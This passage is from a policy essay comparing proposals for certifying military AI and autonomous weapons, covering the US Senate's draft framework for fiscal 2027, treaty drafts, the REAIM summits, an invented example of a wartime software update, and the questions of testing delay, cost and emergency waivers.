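- alignment, meaning that its behaviour stays within commanders' goals, the law and the rules of engagement
- justified confidence, meaning test evidence that it performs reliably, including under stress
- governance, such as oversight, version control and a way to shut it down
- data readiness, meaning training and test data that represent the mission
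- human readiness, meaning that operators and commanders can use it properly.

Human readiness is the criterion closest to a stressed exercise. Browne and Bailey suggest measuring it by training completion, performance in exercises, or a simulator-based certificate that requires operators to respond correctly in AI-assisted scenarios. They compare this with certifying pilots on a new aircraft. Of the three measures, a simulator certificate would show the most about a crew if the scenarios included deliberately planted errors, and training completion would show the least.

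An American standard published in 2021 already defines nine Human Readiness Levels, which track whether designers have taken account of the people who will use a system. The upper levels call for tests with representative users. A programme manager can use the scale to see how far that work has progressed, but it doesn't specify how many errors a crew must catch.

Browne and Bailey don't set such a number either. They say a poor result on alignment or confidence should stop a deployment, but they allow leaders to field a system with a known shortfall when the need is urgent. They also admit that human readiness may lag behind the other criteria, because people can train properly only once the system or a good simulator exists. For a first deployment, they require at least trained key personnel and initial procedures.

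Certifying people and AI together is also difficult because, according to the Pentagon's own guidebook on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense's models and measures of human-autonomy teaming are not yet comprehensive or mature. Testers can still count how many wrong labels people catch in time, which requires no general theory of teamwork, but a single "human readiness" score would suggest more precision than the measures support.

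### The Senate's framework for fiscal 2027

The most consequential American proposal is in the Senate's draft of the annual defence policy bill, which the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June 2026. The draft's AI provisions largely follow a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reported that the committee had never tried to regulate this area before.

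The draft would write the Pentagon's existing review of autonomous weapons into law, so the department could no longer abolish it by rewriting its own directive. The draft would also specify that "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires operators to be able to supervise a system, intervene, stop it and take manual control. The system would have to give them adequate monitoring data and record how it selected targets.

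The draft would require the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, to ensure that systems work as anticipated in realistic conditions against adaptive adversaries. That wording closely follows the current directive, but the draft would assign the task to an office outside the services that buy the weapons. The Arms Control Association points out that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the same office's funding by two-thirds. The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are particularly useful for certification because they are more common than accidents and provide data without loss of life.

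The framework may also apply to software that only gives advice. A bill text on Coons's U.S. Senate page (2026), which the committee apparently drew on, covers both autonomous weapons and AI capabilities that the department uses, with some exemptions. The defence secretary would have to categorise each by the level of human judgment needed to limit risks to personnel and civilians. If that wording survives, the framework could cover the airfield's labelling software even when it runs on a separate screen.

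Requiring that operators be able to intervene is weaker than testing whether they do so in time. Published descriptions of the framework include no minimum time for operators to decide and no minimum share of errors they must catch.

Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* proposes design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* includes a section on standards for networked, autonomous weapons used against small drones.

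None of this was law by early December 2026. The committee reported its bill to the full Senate on 15 June, according to Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). BillTrack50 (2026) records that senators withdrew a motion to take it up on 23 July. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reports that the two chambers were still negotiating a combined version. No final text appears to be public, so the June draft remains the best guide to the Senate's framework, though negotiators could change or drop any part of it.

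### Treaty drafts and summits

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts certain kinds of weapons. In 2019 its members endorsed a set of guiding principles, one of which makes risk assessment part of the design, testing and deployment of new weapons. Negotiating drafts from 2024 and 2025 added rigorous testing, user training and measures against automation bias, but left each state to choose its own tests and pass marks.

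The expert group's work was due to go to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. Members decide by consensus, and a new protocol takes effect only six months after 20 states have accepted it, so the conference could not have put a testing duty into force at once.

States could put such a text into practice through the legal reviews that many of them already carry out on new weapons. *Evaluating the capacity for ‘meaningful human control’ in weapon review processes*, a 2017 discussion paper by the British non-profit Article 36, considered whether stronger national reviews could help to implement future rules. Reviewers would then have to ask whether people can really control the weapon, and a human-machine exercise could supply evidence. But each state would still be judging its own weapon, probably in secret.

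The REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) summits, held in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña in 2026, have a wider scope that includes decision-support software. About 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed the Seoul document, which calls for testing and evaluation. At A Coruña, about 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed commitments on risk assessment, robust testing and training, but the United States and China did not. The commitments are not binding and do not create a certificate.

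### The regimes compared

| Proposal | What is certified | Who certifies | Stressors required | Do crews take part? | What triggers recertification | What a failure stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cummings | The choice of target, and the weapon's ability to identify it | Senior commanders; manufacturers and services | Changing battlefield conditions and hacking; no set levels | As the benchmark | Not specified | Use of the weapon against that kind of target |
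| Tate and colleagues | A system or human-machine team, for stated missions and conditions | A licensing authority | Those in the conditions the licence covers | Yes, if the licence covers a team | Design changes, new requirements, or a set interval for learning systems | That licence; narrower ones can continue |
| Ruzic | The AI model | A red team and an accredited simulation | Degraded and spoofed sensors, old data; no time limit | In training, not at the gate | Not specified, though erratic behaviour can lead to suspension | Operational trials and deployment |
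| Browne and Bailey | The system, its data, its oversight and its users | Defence officials, with independent testers | Varied and adversarial conditions; no time limit | Yes | New failures in service | Deployment, unless leaders accept the shortfall |
| Senate draft | Autonomous weapons and some other AI | Senior reviewers, with DOT&E responsible for performance | Realistic conditions and adaptive adversaries; no time limit described | Not described | Not described | Approval for development or fielding |
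| Convention drafts | Nothing; states test their own weapons | Each state | Left to states | Users receive training | Left to states | Left to states |
| REAIM commitments | Nothing; states make voluntary pledges | Nobody | None | Users receive training | None | Nothing |

None of these regimes specifies how many seconds a crew has to catch an error. Tate and colleagues' licences could most easily include such a limit, because an authority could write "at least 25 seconds' warning" into the conditions, as it might specify light winds.

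### One wartime update, several answers

The differences matter most when commanders are in a hurry. Suppose that during a war the enemy begins sending a new decoy past the airfield's software, version 4. The manufacturer delivers version 5 within days. The gun fires unless the crew stop it, and a quick test gives these invented results:

| | With version 4 | With version 5 | Crew without the software |
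|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised hostile drones that get through | 60% | 10% | 40% |
| Friendly drones shot down in dry weather | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Friendly drones shot down in rain | 1% | 4% | 2% |

Cummings's standard, as written, doesn't apply to a defensive gun. If the base adopted it anyway, version 5 would pass in dry weather but fail in rain, when it shoots down more friendly drones than people do. Version 4 would fail in both conditions because crews working by hand stop more of the disguised drones than it does. The crew therefore couldn't use either version in rain.

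An authority following Tate and colleagues could license version 5 for dry weather immediately. For rain, it might keep version 4, which is already licensed for rain, or decide that the new decoy puts version 4 outside its licensed conditions too. If it kept version 4, the crew would have to switch versions with the weather and remember which mistakes each one makes.

Read literally, Ruzic's proposal would have the red team block version 5 in all weather, because it fails in a way that endangers friendly forces when its sensors are degraded. Version 4 would stay in service and let most of the disguised drones through, unless a commander used the rollback authority to switch it off.

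Browne and Bailey would let leaders cite urgent need to field version 5 immediately, provided they recorded its problem in rain and gave the crew some training. Leaders might instead forbid its use in rain. The framework would allow either decision, so the outcome would depend heavily on who made it.

Published accounts of the Senate draft don't settle whether a software update counts as a new system for review. After fielding, wrong engagements and near misses would go into the incident repository, where another base could learn about a problem that occurs in rain. The convention's drafts and the REAIM commitments would leave the whole decision to the country that owns the gun.

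The effect of waiting can be estimated. If five disguised drones arrive each night, version 4 would let through 30 over ten more days, compared with 5 for version 5. If five friendly drones also return each night and it rains on half the nights, version 5 would shoot down about one more of them than version 4 in that time. Many commanders would accept that trade for drones, but many would refuse it if the friendly aircraft carried people. Without the quick test, the commander would know that version 5 stops the decoy but not how it performs in rain.

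### Delay and cost

Supporters of faster fielding object that an adversary who skips certification will always have newer software. Ruzic replies that hurried fielding is slower in the end, because one accidental attack on allies could halt operations for months, whereas adversarial testing takes weeks. This is plausible, but it depends on how much testing reduces the risk. If testing takes three weeks and an accident would halt operations for six months, testing saves time on average only if it cuts the chance of an accident by at least about 12 percentage points. If a system was already unlikely to cause one, testing has to be justified by the lives at risk.

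A better reply is to make the tests faster. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) recommends several ways to do so:

- Put operators alongside developers early, when design changes are cheapest.
- Give programmes and contractors common, validated simulation tools and shared models of the threat, so that each programme doesn't have to build its own.
- Keep testers, developers and operators talking about which measures matter, and revise those measures as the mission changes.
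- Adapt range-safety rules written for crewed aircraft, since the failure of an uncrewed system puts people at a different kind of risk.

With a shared library of decoy tracks, testers at the airfield could replay the tracks through version 5 on the day it arrives. But these measures mostly save preparation time, and 12 crews still need as many hours at their consoles. Graded licences could reduce the remaining delay by letting the base use the new version in conditions where testing is finished while testers work on the others.

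Cost is a separate objection. Ruzic calls the price of a certification system "a rounding error" next to typical cost overruns, but he offers no estimate and concedes that data covering many allies' equipment would be expensive to collect. A large missile programme could probably absorb the cost, but a small company with a cheap drone detector might not be able to. If the test costs more than the product, officials may buy only from large firms. The House Armed Services Committee has proposed a central register of test sites and regional testing hubs, which could spread the cost of ranges and equipment over many programmes.

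### Secrecy and testers who depend on the developer

An international standard like the one Cummings wants would require countries to share some information about how their weapons fail, which an enemy could also use. Ruzic's red teams would partly solve this problem, because liaison officers from allied forces would see the tests firsthand without anyone publishing the results. That would suit a coalition sharing an airfield, but the public would still have to trust the certificate without seeing the results.

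Testers also depend on developers for information about the system. CNAS warns of "hidden AI", components that use AI without testers or users knowing. It recommends contracts that require companies to explain their design techniques and identify which parts use AI that raises new testing concerns. It also recommends that the Pentagon identify such systems by their characteristics rather than rely on companies or programme offices to report them.

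The proposals differ in how far they trust the developer. Cummings puts the burden of proof on manufacturers and the services, which makes them pay for the evidence but also lets them certify their own work. Ending their indemnity would discourage false certification, which could then cost them money. Tate and colleagues would count a developer's track record as evidence, which may be fair for an experienced firm but could lead to a new product being trusted because of the firm's old reputation. The Senate draft gives the main role to DOT&E, the most independent of the proposed certifiers, though its staff also need data from the programme.

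Even an independent red team could become too cautious, because people may blame it for an accident after it approves a system but will rarely trace a soldier's death to a system it blocked. Requiring the team to state in writing the harm a delay would cause, as well as what it found, would make excessive caution easier to spot.

### Waivers in an emergency

A power to block fielding means little if a commander can ignore it, but a regime with no exceptions would be hard to defend when an untested system is the only protection available. Ruzic comes close to allowing no exceptions, since he doesn't want managers to declare a dangerous weakness an acceptable risk. Browne and Bailey allow exceptions and rely on documentation to prevent misuse. Experience with hurried approvals suggests that documentation is not enough, because a temporary exception becomes permanent if nobody has to revisit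 it.

The expiry conditions that Richard and colleagues want for test evidence would suit waivers too. An official outside the programme could let the airfield use version 5 for 14 days, in dry weather only, while testing continues. If nobody produces the missing evidence by then, the waiver expires. The official could renew it, but only under their own name and after reviewing the incidents of the past fortnight.

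Congress has already taken an interest in exceptions to the current rules. LawAI, a legal research group, lists an "Autonomous Weapons Waiver Policy" among the notable provisions of the fiscal 2026 defence act. Reports of each waiver would at least let legislators see whether waivers had become routine.

### What armed forces have tried

No military appears to have publicly put an AI system through any of these regimes in full, but several parts of them exist. The US Army certified its Patriot crews, but its drills did not test their judgment. Safety boards already approve weapons and lasers. Ruzic writes that cyber red teams can already block systems on network-security grounds, and he wants teams that test targeting AI to have the same power. In the Air Force's DASH sprints, programmers sat with the operators and revised their tools, much as CNAS recommends, but no certification depended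 on the results.

Other parts are still only proposals, including Cummings's international standards, Tate and colleagues' method for building a system licence from licences for its parts, and Browne and Bailey's combined assessment of AI and its users. The Senate's incident repository could start soonest, because it needs a law and a database but no new research on testing. It would also give later certifiers a record, which they now lack, of how often crews and their software go wrong in ordinary service.
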